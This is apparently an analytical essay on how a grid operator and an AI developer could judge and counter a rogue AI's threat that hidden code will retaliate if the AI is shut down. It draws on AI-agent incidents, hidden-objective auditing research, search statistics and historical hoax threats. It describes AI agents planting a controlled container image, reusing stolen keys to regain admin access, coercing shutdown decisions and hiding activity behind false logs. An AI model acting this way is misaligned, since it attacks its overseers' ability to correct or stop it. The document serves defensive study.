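In a case closer to an implant, OpenAI found that agents had replaced a trusted container image in the company's package service with one they controlled, again to pass the test. The replacement would have run if OpenAI's systems had started or restarted a certain kind of test machine. OpenAI confirmed the swap from the records and found no evidence that any machine had loaded the image.

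Removing all the code would not have been enough, because on 19 July agents running a different OpenAI model found a secret key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service, and used it to regain administrator access. Only an agent that was still running could use the key, so it couldn't have served as a retaliation trigger by itself. But if an operator switched off one AI and left its stolen keys valid, another copy could use them to get back in and plant a trigger.

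### Can the model be made to tell?

The developer could also question the AI. After the July attack, nobody outside OpenAI could question the main model involved, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers couldn't use it either. A developer that wants to question its AI has to keep a working copy that is cut off from every network.

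In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that grade AI answers, and to conceal this aim. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

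Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. Another adapted its answers to the user's gender but denied having this information. In most of their tests, the best way to uncover the secret was to write the opening words of an admission as the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. Methods that read the model's internal activity also helped.

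Later work has used more varied secrets. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a set of 56 models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which the models do not disclose when asked. How easily an AI investigator found the behaviour depended greatly on how the researchers had trained it in. Extra training against disclosure made the behaviour harder to find.

OpenAI has tried training a model to confess instead. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), the model wrote a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions, and the researchers rewarded that report only for honesty. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. These reports are closer to what the operator needs because they cover what the model had just done. But a model that wanted to protect a trigger would have a much stronger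 motive to lie than one that had cut a corner in a test.

#### Why a planted secret is easier to find

Training had put the planted secrets into the models themselves. An AI that installed code last month would instead have learned the code's location during a particular run. The location would be in that run's working memory or in notes, and a fresh copy of the model would not have it. The July agents had a similar problem when their computing environment reset and their memory went back to an earlier state, so some of them backed up their notes on the message board.

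To question the AI that made the threat, the developer would have to restore its saved run, not just load the model. A developer with the complete run can read most of the information the AI had without questioning it. Questioning is most useful when part of the record is missing or the AI has written notes that only it can interpret.

Forcing the beginning of a model's answer can also produce false confessions. If a developer makes a model start with "The code is on these machines:", a bluffing model may complete the sentence with invented names. The developer could start the answer of a copy that has had no contact with the grid with the same words. If the copy gives similar names, the first model's names are probably guesses.

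The operator can test a confession by inspecting the machines the AI names, but a denial gives the operator nothing to inspect. If 20 of 20,000 machines had implants, a random guess would find one only once in a thousand tries, so a single correct name would be strong evidence that the AI knew where its code was.

A fresh copy might still help the staff decide where to look. Wijk and colleagues found that two of the July agents had apparently independently invented the same kind of personal mailbox, and that agents often understood messages that seemed too cryptic for anyone else. If copies of a model tend to think alike, the developer could give one a realistic simulation of the grid and see which machines it would choose. The staff could then examine those machines first.

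## What does a search that finds nothing prove?

Suppose the grid operator's staff have scanned the network, imaged the machines where the AI most likely hid code, and found none. A trigger is now less likely, but how much less depends on the chance that this search would have found one if it existed.

### The arithmetic of an empty search

If 100 of 1,000 networks like the operator's contain a trigger, searches with a detection probability of 80% would find 80 of the triggers and miss 20. Searches of the 900 networks without a trigger would also find nothing, so 920 searches would come up empty. Only 20 of those 920 networks have a trigger, so an empty search lowers the probability that a network has one from 10% to about 2.2%.

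With a prior p and a detection probability d, the general formula is

posterior = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The numerator, p(1 − d), is the chance that a trigger exists and the search misses it. The denominator is the chance that the search finds nothing, which is p(1 − d) plus the chance that there is no trigger, 1 − p.

The table applies the formula to three people with different priors. The first two rows use the earlier example of imaging 1,000 machines at random and assume that specialists recognise any implant on a machine they image.

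| Detection probability | Prior 10% | Prior 50% | Prior 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (1,000 random machines, one implant) | 9.5% | 48.7% | 89.5% |
| 64% (1,000 random machines, 20 implants) | 3.8% | 26.5% | 76.4% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 16.7% | 64.3% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 31.0% |

Suppose someone is 90% sure that the trigger exists, and then a search that would find 80% of such triggers finds nothing. They can still reasonably think that the trigger probably exists.

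A second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. If it also has an 80% chance of detecting a trigger, and its misses are independent of the first search's, it finds 16 of the 20 remaining triggers. That leaves four in 904 networks, or about 0.4%. If both searches miss the same things, the second finds none of the 20 and the probability stays at 2.2%. Scanning twice with the same list of indicators of compromise comes close to this.

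Most pairs of searches fall in between. Suppose the 10% prior consists of an 8% chance that the code is on ordinary disks and a 2% chance that it is only in firmware. If a search has a 95% chance of finding code on disks but can't see firmware, finding nothing lowers the total to about 2.6%. Repeating the search and finding nothing again lowers it only to about 2.2%, because nearly all the remaining probability is in the firmware. The staff would do better to spend the time checking firmware, even with a less reliable method.

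Search planners use the same formula to find missing aircraft. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* gives an example based on Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014. If an area has a 20% chance of holding the wreck and the equipment would find it there 80% of the time, a search that finds nothing still leaves nearly a 5% chance that the wreck is there. The probability removed from that area moves to other parts of the ocean, since the aircraft must be somewhere. When the grid operator's search finds nothing, some of the probability moves to the possibility that the AI was bluffing.

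### When the estimate of d is wrong

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Its two flight recorders each had a beacon that should have emitted underwater sound signals for about 40 days. Two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing, although on-site tests indicated that their equipment worked, according to Metron's *In Search of AF 447* (2019).

French investigators later asked analysts at Metron, an American company, to map where the wreck might be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the analysts judged the failed search. They put the chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres at 90%, and the chance that a beacon had survived the crash at 80%. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one. If they survived or failed together,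 the chance was 72%. The analysts thought the second case more likely and settled on 77%.

The wreck turned out to be in an area the ships had searched thoroughly. Both beacons had probably failed, so the ships had almost no chance of hearing them. The equipment tests had shown only that the ships could hear a beacon that was transmitting. Similarly, a malware scanner can pass every test against known malware and still have no chance of recognising code an AI wrote last month.

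Stone and colleagues had doubted that the beacons worked, so they drew a second map that assumed neither did. The wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map. An undersea search guided by the analysts' work found it in April 2011, after a week.

Two of the analysts' precautions would suit the grid operator. The analysts never put a sensor's detection probability above 90%, because manufacturers' and operators' estimates had proved optimistic in earlier searches. With that limit, one empty search can't lower a 10% prior below about 1.1%. They also allowed for a search failing for unknown reasons. Aircraft had looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any, and the analysts gave a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for most of that time.

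### Hiding test implants

To estimate d for a new kind of code, the operator can have a separate team hide harmless test implants on the network without telling the searchers where. The share that the searchers find estimates their chance of finding a real one. The sonar crews looking for Flight 447 got a similar check by accident when they detected small objects such as oil drums on the seabed, which showed that the sonar was working.

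A small test gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate, d. If the searchers find 16 of 20 test implants, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. For a trigger with a single copy, a search that finds nothing would then lower a 10% prior probability that the trigger exists to between 0.6% and 4.6%. To show with 95% confidence that d is at least 95%, the team would have to hide 59 test implants and the searchers would have to find every one.

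The test implants also have to resemble the real code, but nobody knows what that looks like. The team should therefore use several kinds, including files, scheduled tasks and code that exists only in memory, and report the detection rate for each, because an overall rate of 80% could hide a complete failure on one kind. The measured rates will probably still be too high, because test implants don't move or delete themselves when they detect a search, as an AI's code might.

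Even a careful search plan depends on the searchers' beliefs about where to look. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability of a uniformly optimal search plan*, gives examples in which the plan that searchers estimate to be best is not the one most likely to succeed. Hong also proves that the true detection probability of such a plan approaches 100% as the search time grows without limit, but this is little help to an operator who has only a few weeks to search.

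### Iraq's missing weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme, its chemical and biological weapons, and missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Inspectors left in 1998 and returned in November 2002 under Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat.

In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) reported more than 400 inspections at more than 300 sites, all without notice. The inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions, though experts had concluded that one of Iraq's declared missiles exceeded the range limit. Iraq still couldn't account for many banned items, including, according to one document, some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix warned the Council not to assume that these items existed, but he didn't rule it out.

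This did little to reassure American leaders. The Pentagon's *Secretary Rumsfeld quotes President Bush* records a January 2003 briefing at which Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld quoted President George W. Bush. Bush had said that inspectors couldn't uncover weapons hidden in a vast country, and that Saddam Hussein was responsible for proving that Iraq had disarmed. Rumsfeld went further, suggesting that the lack of new finds "could be evidence in and of itself of Iraq's noncooperation", according to the broadcaster RFE/RL.

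Bush was in effect arguing that d was low, which is a legitimate reason to give an empty search little weight. But Rumsfeld's remark doesn't support the claim that the weapons existed. Inspectors were bound to find no weapons if there were none, so an empty search could never be more likely with weapons than without them. The posterior equals the prior if d is zero, and is lower than the prior for any higher d. Rumsfeld had a better argument when he complained that Iraq wasn't showing how it had dismantled its old programmes, because that was separate evidence.

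American intelligence analysts had reasoned in a similar way. The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* found that they had come to require evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons, and that some treated contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. When Iraq said it had bought aluminium tubes for rockets, analysts who believed the tubes were for enriching uranium dismissed this as a cover story, even though the tubes matched those in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996. The analysts' suspicion was reasonable at first, since Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991, but the commission concluded that it became a theory that almost nothing could disprove.

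The inspections could also have corrected the intelligence. Blix said that one tip from a government had led his teams to hidden documents about uranium enrichment, but other tips had led to sites with nothing banned. Each failed tip was a reason to trust its source less.

By June 2003 American forces controlled Iraq, and Blix told the Security Council that his commission had found no evidence of continuing programmes or significant quantities of banned items. UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reports that he again declined to conclude that none existed.

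#### What the Iraq Survey Group concluded

The US-led Iraq Survey Group then searched with advantages Blix had lacked, including captured documents and former leaders in custody. The group's *Regime Strategic Intent* concludes that Iraq's capability had essentially been gone since 1991, although Saddam hoped to recreate it once UN sanctions ended. According to the commission, the group found no stockpiles of biological weapons and no substantial stockpiles of chemical ones. But the Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry, notes that the group's head, Charles Duelfer, left open a small possibility that some weapons remained.

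Iraq had made its own disarmament hard to prove. War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* explains that Saddam ordered the destruction of the weapons in the summer of 1991 without keeping the documents that could have proved it. A former deputy prime minister told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam wanted scientists to keep their knowledge in their heads, since inspectors might find papers. Blix's experts doubted that anyone could still measure the chemicals and anthrax that Iraq said it had poured into the ground years earlier.

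Accounts differ on whether Saddam also wanted people to remain in doubt. Duelfer's inspectors found that he had deliberately kept the matter ambiguous, mainly to deter Iran, and that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had the weapons (RFE/RL). A later article in War on the Rocks rejects the claim about Iran as a persistent myth.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) offers an explanation that doesn't require a deliberate bluff. Iraq's leaders thought that sanctions were unlikely to be lifted if they revealed more about past weapons programmes, but continuing to deny the programmes also kept the sanctions in place. When Iraq disclosed more in 1995, including its biological weapons, inspectors and American leaders became more convinced that it was hiding something.

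If an AI bluffed and later admitted it, it would have a similar problem, because it couldn't produce code that it had never written. Complete records of its activity would support its account, as the missing documents could have supported Iraq's, so its developer should preserve them. The grid operator should also write down its estimate of d before the search begins. Otherwise, managers who fear the trigger can explain away a clean result, and those who don't want to pay for a rebuild can overstate what it proves.

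### Rebuilding instead of searching

Rebuilding a machine erases its disk, so nobody has to recognise the hidden code there and d no longer matters.

In August 2026 an attacker took over the account behind two widely used families of npm packages, keyv and cacheable, and released a worm that spread to more than 440 packages. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026), by an incident handler for the security training organisation SANS, advised victims that automated build machines, and any other machine on which the malware had definitely run, should be "rebuilt, not cleaned". Researchers had published lists of the files the worm left behind, but the attacker could have run any command on an infected machine, so nobody could be sure the lists were complete. The grid operator has even more reason to rebuild because it has no such list.

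A rebuild can still leave several things behind:

- **Firmware.** Erasing a disk doesn't change the firmware in the disk itself, the network card or the motherboard. Staff can reinstall some firmware from the manufacturer's copy, but may have to replace other parts.
- **Backups.** Because a backup may be infected, it is safer to reinstall programs from their original source and restore only data, after checking it for scripts and scheduled tasks.
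- **Stolen credentials.** Stolen passwords and keys still work after every machine has a new disk, so staff have to replace them too.
- **The trusted source.** If the intruder altered the standard installation that staff copy to every machine, the rebuild would spread the implant.

The code can also spread to clean machines from ones that staff haven't yet rebuilt. To prevent this on a network of 20,000 machines, the operator would need to set up a clean network, keep it disconnected from the old one, and move machines into it one group at a time.

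A rebuild can lower the risk about as much as an empty search, but it provides no evidence about whether the AI was bluffing. If there is a 10% chance of a trigger and a 2% chance that any trigger would survive the rebuild, the remaining risk is 0.2%. An empty search with a 98% chance of detecting a trigger would leave about the same risk. It would also lower the staff's estimate of the chance that there had ever been a trigger, which would stay at 10% after a rebuild. If the staff copy the disks before erasing them, specialists can examine the copies later without a deadline.

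### Code that reacts to a search or removal

An AI could also warn the operator that searching for its code, or trying to remove it, will set the code off. On 26 August 1980, men posing as delivery workers left a bomb containing about 1,000 pounds of dynamite in Harvey's, a casino hotel in Stateline, Nevada. John Birges, who had lost a fortune gambling there, had built it. According to Task & Purpose's *How An IED Found In A Nevada Casino 'Defeated' An FBI Bomb Squad in 1980*, the accompanying letter demanded $3 million and began with a similar warning: "Do not move or tilt this bomb".

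Technicians evacuated the hotel, shut off the gas and studied the bomb with X-rays for more than a day. They then tried to separate the detonators from the dynamite with a small explosive charge before the bomb could react. But they didn't know about a second power source in the lower part of the device, and the attempt set off the bomb. Laughing Squid's *Former FBI Agent Recounts How They Defeated the 'Undefeatable Bomb' at Harvey's Casino in 1980* quotes a retired FBI agent as saying that it detonated as designed. The explosion caused about $18 million in damage, but nobody was hurt.

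The technicians at Harvey's could see the bomb, but the grid operator has only the AI's warning. A bluffing AI would have at least as much reason to give that warning as one with a real trigger, because the warning discourages a search that might expose the bluff. It therefore shouldn't raise the staff's estimate of the probability that a trigger exists. The staff should still consider the warning when choosing their methods, since real malware does react to attempts to remove it.

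The August 2026 worm, for example, checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, as the May worm had. When the token failed, it ran a command that the attacker had supplied and could change remotely. Marinho pointed out that nobody could therefore know in advance whether revoking the token would destroy data, reinstall the malware or do nothing. After running the command, the monitoring program deleted its own files, and it did so after 24 hours even if the token never failed. A search the next day might find no trace of it. Marinho told victims to copy those files before removing anything.

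#### Working on copies

Unlike a bomb squad, engineers can practise on a copy. If a server is a virtual machine, they can copy its disk and memory from outside without running a program on it, so code on the server is unlikely to detect the copying. They can then try to remove the implant from the copy on an isolated network. If the copy wipes itself, they have lost nothing and learned something about what triggers it, and they can try again on a fresh copy.

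Removing the trigger successfully from a copy doesn't guarantee that the removal will work on the real machine. The real machine may have a second trigger in its firmware, or another machine may be monitoring whether the first is still running. Either would be like the second power source at Harvey's. So the staff should plan for the real removal to fail, as the technicians did when they evacuated the hotel. For a grid, they should make offline copies of the control systems and test that they can restore them. Engineers should also be ready to run substations by hand.

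#### When disconnecting starts the countdown

Marinho advised victims of the August worm to disconnect infected machines from the network first, but to leave them switched on because the memory might hold evidence. Like the May worm, the August worm set off its code when GitHub rejected a request, and a disconnected machine would not receive that rejection. Disconnecting could have been disastrous with the November 2025 worm, which GitLab found was triggered by losing access to both GitHub and npm.

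The AI claims that a missing signal will start the 48-hour countdown, so disconnecting the grid's machines from the internet could start it just as shutting down the AI would. If the staff have identified the connection that carries the signal, they can leave it open and block everything else while they work. But the AI could also use that connection to send new instructions.

The staff could instead cut the links between the ordinary servers and the control systems. Code on a server might still run, but it couldn't reach the systems it was supposed to wipe. If the code was already on the control systems, this wouldn't help, and the operator would have to rely on its offline copies.

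Switching off a suspect machine stops its code only until the machine restarts. The code may then compare the clock with the time of the last signal and fire immediately if more than 48 hours have passed. The staff should therefore remove the old disk, copy it on separate equipment, and start the machine only from a newly installed disk.

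## What does it cost to ignore the claim, and what does it cost to act on it?

The grid operator's staff could ignore the threat and let the AI's developer shut the AI down, ask the developer to comply and leave it running, or isolate and rebuild their machines before the shutdown. The developer makes the final decision, but we assume at first that it does whatever the operator asks.

### When a rebuild pays

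If the operator ignores the threat, its expected loss is the probability of a working trigger multiplied by the damage. A 10% chance of $2 billion in damage comes to $200 million. A rebuild costs $100 million whether or not the trigger exists. If p is the probability, D the damage and C the cost of the rebuild, rebuilding is cheaper when

pD > C, or p > C / D

Here C / D is 5%, so the operator should rebuild if it puts the probability that the trigger exists at 10%. If a search with an 80% chance of detecting the trigger finds nothing, that probability falls to 2.2%. The expected loss is then about $43 million, and a rebuild would cost more than it saves.

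The same figures show how much the search is worth. It has an 8% chance of finding a trigger, after which the operator would pay for the rebuild, and a 2% chance of missing one that later does $2 billion in damage. Searching first therefore has an expected cost, apart from the search itself, of

8% × $100 million + 2% × $2 billion = $48 million

That is $52 million less than rebuilding immediately, so the operator should search first if searching costs less than that. But a search with a detection probability below about 53% would waste money, because finding nothing would leave the probability that the trigger exists above 5%, and the operator would rebuild anyway.

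The operator could also rebuild only part of the network. Suppose that any trigger has an 80% chance of having all its code on the 2,000 machines that can reach the control systems. Rebuilding those machines would cost $10 million and reduce the risk from 10% to 2%. Rebuilding the other 18,000 would cost $90 million but prevent an expected loss of only $40 million. The operator should stop after the first 2,000, provided that code elsewhere can't reinfect them.

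### What the simple model leaves out

The threshold depends heavily on the damage. If a blackout could do $20 billion in harm, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and the operator should rebuild even though the search found nothing. Some losses, such as deaths in hospitals without power, are irreversible, which is a reason to act at a lower probability than the dollar calculation suggests.

The operator may not bear all the damage. If $1.5 billion of the $2 billion would fall on its customers, the operator's own threshold for rebuilding is 20%. At a probability of 10%, it would therefore save money by not rebuilding, which would leave its customers at risk. A government could correct this by paying for part of the rebuild or by ordering it.

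A rebuild can also fail, either because the code survives it or because the work sets the code off. If f is the chance that the trigger fires anyway, the threshold becomes

C / (D × (1 − f))

This is still only about 5.1% with f at 2%. It rises to 10% with f at 50%, and the operator then has nothing to gain on average from rebuilding. If the work sets off the trigger, the operator suffers the same damage as if it had ignored the threat, damage it might have avoided by complying.

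Suppose a rebuild takes two months, and each month the AI has a 1% chance of doing $5 billion in harm by other means. Waiting then adds $100 million to the expected cost, which raises the threshold to 10%. If the AI is more dangerous than that, the developer should shut it down immediately and accept the risk of a trigger. The developer could reduce the cost of waiting by removing most of the AI's permissions, as long as this doesn't interrupt the signal.

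If the developer won't wait two months, the staff should first rebuild the control systems and the machines that can reach them. Rebuilding half the machines at random would almost certainly leave some of the 20 implants in place.

Complying looks cheap at first because nobody has to pay for a rebuild. But the code stays in place, so the AI can make another demand. If each concession costs $25 million, four will cost the operator and developer as much as a rebuild and leave them facing the same threat. A network outage could also stop the signal by accident. If the AI was bluffing, the extra time could let it plant a real trigger. Complying temporarily makes more sense as a way to gain time for a rebuild than as a way to settle the matter.

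### When threats keep coming

A response that makes sense for one threat can work badly as a general rule. Suppose 100 operators each receive a threat, and ten of the threats are real. If all the operators ignore the threats, the ten triggers do $20 billion in damage. If they all rebuild, they spend $10 billion. If they all comply, they avoid both costs for now, but 90 AIs will have stayed on by bluffing.

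Other AIs might learn from how defenders respond. If defenders always yield to a 10% chance that a claim is true, every AI facing shutdown has a reason to bluff. Suppose AIs make 1,000 claims over the next year and ten are real. Each claim would then have only a 1% chance of being true, and rebuilding every network would cost $100 billion to prevent $20 billion in damage. An AI that could plant a real trigger would also have more reason to do so, in case defenders became harder to fool.

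Never yielding removes the reward for bluffing, but if the operators also refuse to protect themselves, the ten real triggers still do $20 billion in damage. The rule would also be hard to keep after engineers had recovered a working implant, because they would have to tell the public that they were going ahead with the shutdown on principle. An AI that expected refusal would have less reason to plant a trigger as a bargaining tool, but it could still plant one for revenge.

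Defenders can partly avoid this dilemma by protecting themselves without giving the AI what it wants. They can search for the trigger, make backups and rebuild systems while the developer postpones the shutdown but refuses to cancel it. A bluffer could still gain two months this way, though cutting the AI's permissions would make that time less useful to it. Even a short delay may tempt an AI that has nothing left to lose. Only a policy of never delaying shutdowns would remove the temptation completely, and a developer can safely follow that policy only if the possible victims are prepared for retaliation.

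### How the US has judged nuclear threats

American officials have had to judge threats they couldn't immediately check since at least 1970, when the mayor of Orlando, Florida, found a typed note on his windshield. Its writer claimed to have hidden a nuclear device in the city and demanded money and safe passage out of the country. According to Reed, whose history of the government's response draws on a 2012 conference talk, a second note contained a drawing of the device that an expert considered roughly accurate. The note's return address led the police to an abandoned house. Neighbours mentioned a boy who mowed the lawn there, and the 14-year-old's handwriting matched the note.

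In 1974 someone demanded $200,000 and threatened to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston. Two US nuclear security officials, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), describe the search that followed as a debacle. Scientists and their equipment arrived at different airports, and the team had no power drills to install radiation detectors in its rented vans. The government then created the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST).

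#### Three tests

NEST couldn't search a city every time someone sent a threatening letter, so the government needed a way to decide which threats were credible. Allen and Buckley's *Nuclear and Radiological Threats* dates the programme that does this to 1977. According to The Black Vault's *Using Stylistic Analysis to Assess Threat Messages*, the programme brought together specialists from the Syracuse Research Corporation, RAND and two nuclear weapons laboratories.

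According to Reed, assessors consider whether the device is technically feasible, whether the plan is practical to carry out, and whether the writer's behaviour suggests the resolve to do it. Two teams work on each case to check each other's conclusions, and then advise officials on whether to send anyone.

The grid operator could use the same tests. Its engineers could judge whether code could wipe this type of control system, and its security staff could judge whether the AI had the access and time to install it. The behavioural test is harder to apply to an AI. In the Wilmington uranium case, analysts correctly inferred from the extortionist's letter that he had no technical training and probably worked at the plant. An AI's writing style is weak evidence of what it has done, so the assessors would learn more from how the same model behaved in earlier incidents and tests.

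#### How many were real?

Almost all of the nuclear threats were hoaxes. By 1986 the FBI had investigated more than 70, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Unit*. NEST had responded to 20 of them, and all but the Wilmington case were hoaxes. Richelson's *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (2009) counts more than 100 threats and incidents over a longer period but only a dozen deployments, so the two sources probably define a response differently. Reed puts the total since 1970 at about 350 and says virtually all were hoaxes.

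If one threat in 350 was real, the base rate is about 0.3%. The grid operator shouldn't use that figure as its prior, because few people can get nuclear material, whereas AI agents have already broken into company networks. Assessors also can't count a threat as a hoax just because no harm followed. Dormant code may do nothing for years because its condition never occurs, and if the developer gave in and left the AI running, no one could tell from the lack of damage whether the trigger existed.

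A threat can remain unresolved, as one did in New York in 1975. An extortionist threatened to explode a nuclear bomb in the city unless paid $30 million, and enclosed a drawing that suggested real knowledge of nuclear physics. The FBI left a fake ransom at the agreed place. Nobody collected it, and the extortionist never wrote again.

Another reason to be selective about searches, besides the low base rate, is that sending a team helps only if it can find the weapon. The value of a search is the probability that the threat is real multiplied by the probability of detection and the damage that finding the weapon would prevent. In 1975, an extortionist told Union Oil, a company in Los Angeles, that a bomb was on its property. Knowing the location made NEST's search feasible, and about 40 people searched for three days before concluding that the threat was a hoax. But an international task force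 warned in 1986 that finding a shielded weapon hidden in a city would be almost impossible.

#### Knowing when to stop

In October 2001 the CIA told President George W. Bush about a source's report that terrorists might have obtained a nuclear weapon and could be taking it to New York. NEST and the FBI began driving vans with radiation detectors past storage units, warehouses and shipping companies. Their list grew to more than 900 places, and when they reached the end they started again. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says the search lasted almost four years without one genuinely worrying reading. Earlier accounts had suggested that it ended within weeks, after the CIA learned that the report was wrong.

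Repeating the route could have caught a weapon that arrived later, but not one the detectors couldn't sense. The grid operator could avoid an endless search by deciding beforehand how low the probability must be to stop. In the simple model, it can stop considering a full rebuild once the probability is below 5%, and further searching is worthwhile only if it would save more than it costs.

Searchers are right to continue after finding nothing if they have other evidence that something is there, as a 2005 case shows. A radiation detector in a Sri Lankan port raised an alarm, but the container had already left on one of as many as six ships. Indian officials reported that they had checked the most likely container and found nothing. NEST teams then boarded other ships and also found nothing, which worried them more, because something had set off the detector. American officials persuaded India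 to inspect the container again with better equipment, and the inspectors found a disused industrial radiation source. The grid operator has no equivalent of that alarm, so a search that finds nothing should reassure its staff.

### The school threats of December 2015

On 15 December 2015, officials in Los Angeles and New York reached opposite decisions about almost identical emails. According to WNYC's *NYPD Deems Threat That Closed LA Schools a Hoax* (2015), the writer claimed to be a bullied student who would attack every school with "138 comrades", using bombs, nerve gas and machine guns. Like the AI, the writer claimed that some weapons were already in place. Ross (2015), in *What's in the Bogus Email Threatening NYC, LA Schools*, quotes a passage about bombs in lockers at several New York schools.

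Los Angeles closed its 900 schools, which had about 640,000 students, while police and school officials searched every building. They reopened the schools the next day after concluding the threat wasn't credible. Education Week (2016) reports that the superintendent, Ramon Cortines, had been especially cautious because terrorists had recently shot and killed 14 people in nearby San Bernardino.

New York kept its schools open. Its police commissioner, William Bratton, thought the plot resembled the television series *Homeland* and doubted that a jihadist would write "Allah" without a capital letter. The mayor, Bill de Blasio, called the message generic and outlandish and pointed out that the sender had threatened several school systems at once. He thought closing the schools would be a disservice to the whole country.

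The spelling was weak evidence of a hoax, since a dangerous person can type carelessly and a real attacker need not have been a jihadist. The duplicate emails were much stronger evidence, because one student couldn't plausibly have prepared attacks on every school in two distant cities. But Los Angeles officials may not have known about the duplicate when they decided. NPR (2015) reports that the city's mayor, Eric Garcetti, said New York officials saw their email later, when they already knew it wasn't the only one.

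An operator that receives a threat from an AI should therefore ask the developer and other companies whether anyone has received a similar one. Duplicates would be less conclusive than they were for the schools, because an AI can copy code into many networks. But if 50 companies had each been told that 20 of their machines would fail after 48 hours, the identical numbers would suggest that the AI had made them up.

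#### What closing the schools cost

*Here's How Much Closing Schools for a Terror Threat Cost L.A* (Chan, 2015) reports that the Los Angeles district estimated it might lose $29 million in state funding because students hadn't attended, and that a state office thought the loss could be closer to $50 million. *Five Factors Leaders Consider Before Closing Schools to Respond to Threats* (Blad, 2015) quotes a report that the head of the state's schools was certain the district would keep the money.

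Even if the state had withheld the money, it would have remained in public hands. The losses to the public as a whole came from police overtime, parents' lost wages, missed lessons, and the meals that poorer students normally got at school. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the total. The grid operator should also count what its customers would lose if it had to take equipment offline for the rebuild.

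Protective measures can also kill people. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, radiation measurements by NEST and others helped persuade officials not to order a general evacuation. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credits this with saving lives, because people almost always die in mass evacuations, for example in traffic accidents or when carers have to move the sick.

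The decision in Los Angeles could still have been reasonable, even though New York judged the email better. If closing the schools cost $29 million and would have prevented an attack whose harm officials valued at $10 billion, it was worthwhile if the probability of an attack was above about 0.3%. Closing was less worthwhile if the attackers could have waited a day, or if officials expected every closure to encourage more emails. Houston and Miami soon received similar threats and kept their schools open, but some smaller districts, including Nashua in New Hampshire, closed theirs.

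### What a government could do in 2026

A government may be able to order a shutdown that the developer has delayed or refused. Scroxton (2026), in *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, reports that two members of the US Congress introduced a bill in July 2026 to let the federal government shut down rogue AI models in an emergency. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it is unclear who would use this power, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), call this kind of law bad policy inspired by science fiction. A retaliation trigger is one case in which using a kill switch would cause damage.

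#### Cutting the power

American officials currently couldn't cut off a rogue AI's electricity both quickly and legally, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026). The paper places cutting off electricity last on a ladder of six measures because it is the most expensive and the least precise. The table adds each measure's possible effect on the trigger that the AI described to the grid operator.

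| Measure | Why it might fail, according to Colgan and colleagues | Possible effect on the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely | None, unless the AI notices and reacts |
| Disconnect it or revoke its credentials | It has accounts that nobody knows about | Stops the signal if the AI needs that connection or account |
| Shut down the model | Copies are running on other companies' machines | Stops the signal, unless a copy keeps sending it |
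| Shut down the data centre | Its operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | The same as shutting down the model |
| Make internet companies cut the data centre off | They miss one of its connections | Stops the signal if they succeed |
| Cut the data centre's grid power | Backup power keeps it running | Stops the signal when the backup power runs out |

Only monitoring leaves the signal alone, so even an official who disconnected the AI as a mild first step could start the 48-hour countdown.

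Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that officials can locate. In their example, a company has customised an AI for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The AI breaks into several hundred organisations, extracts payments from them and gives the company false logs. The developer of the original model can't shut down the customised version because it has no control over it. Even at a known site, backup generators might keep the AI running, as they did for data centres in two recent incidents when the grid connection failed. Cutting the power also wouldn't help if the AI could move elsewhere faster than officials could issue an order.

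They also warn that an AI could coerce the people who would otherwise order its shutdown. Even a false retaliation claim might do this. Officials who can't agree on whether to believe it may delay the shutdown until the AI has copied itself elsewhere.

#### Extreme measures

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three options the United States could use against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the survival of the government. It finds none of them reliable.

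One option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. Nobody can predict how much equipment this would destroy, because buildings block some of the pulse. A metal-sided building without windows would weaken it tenfold. The explosions could cripple the power grid that people need, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a nuclear attack.

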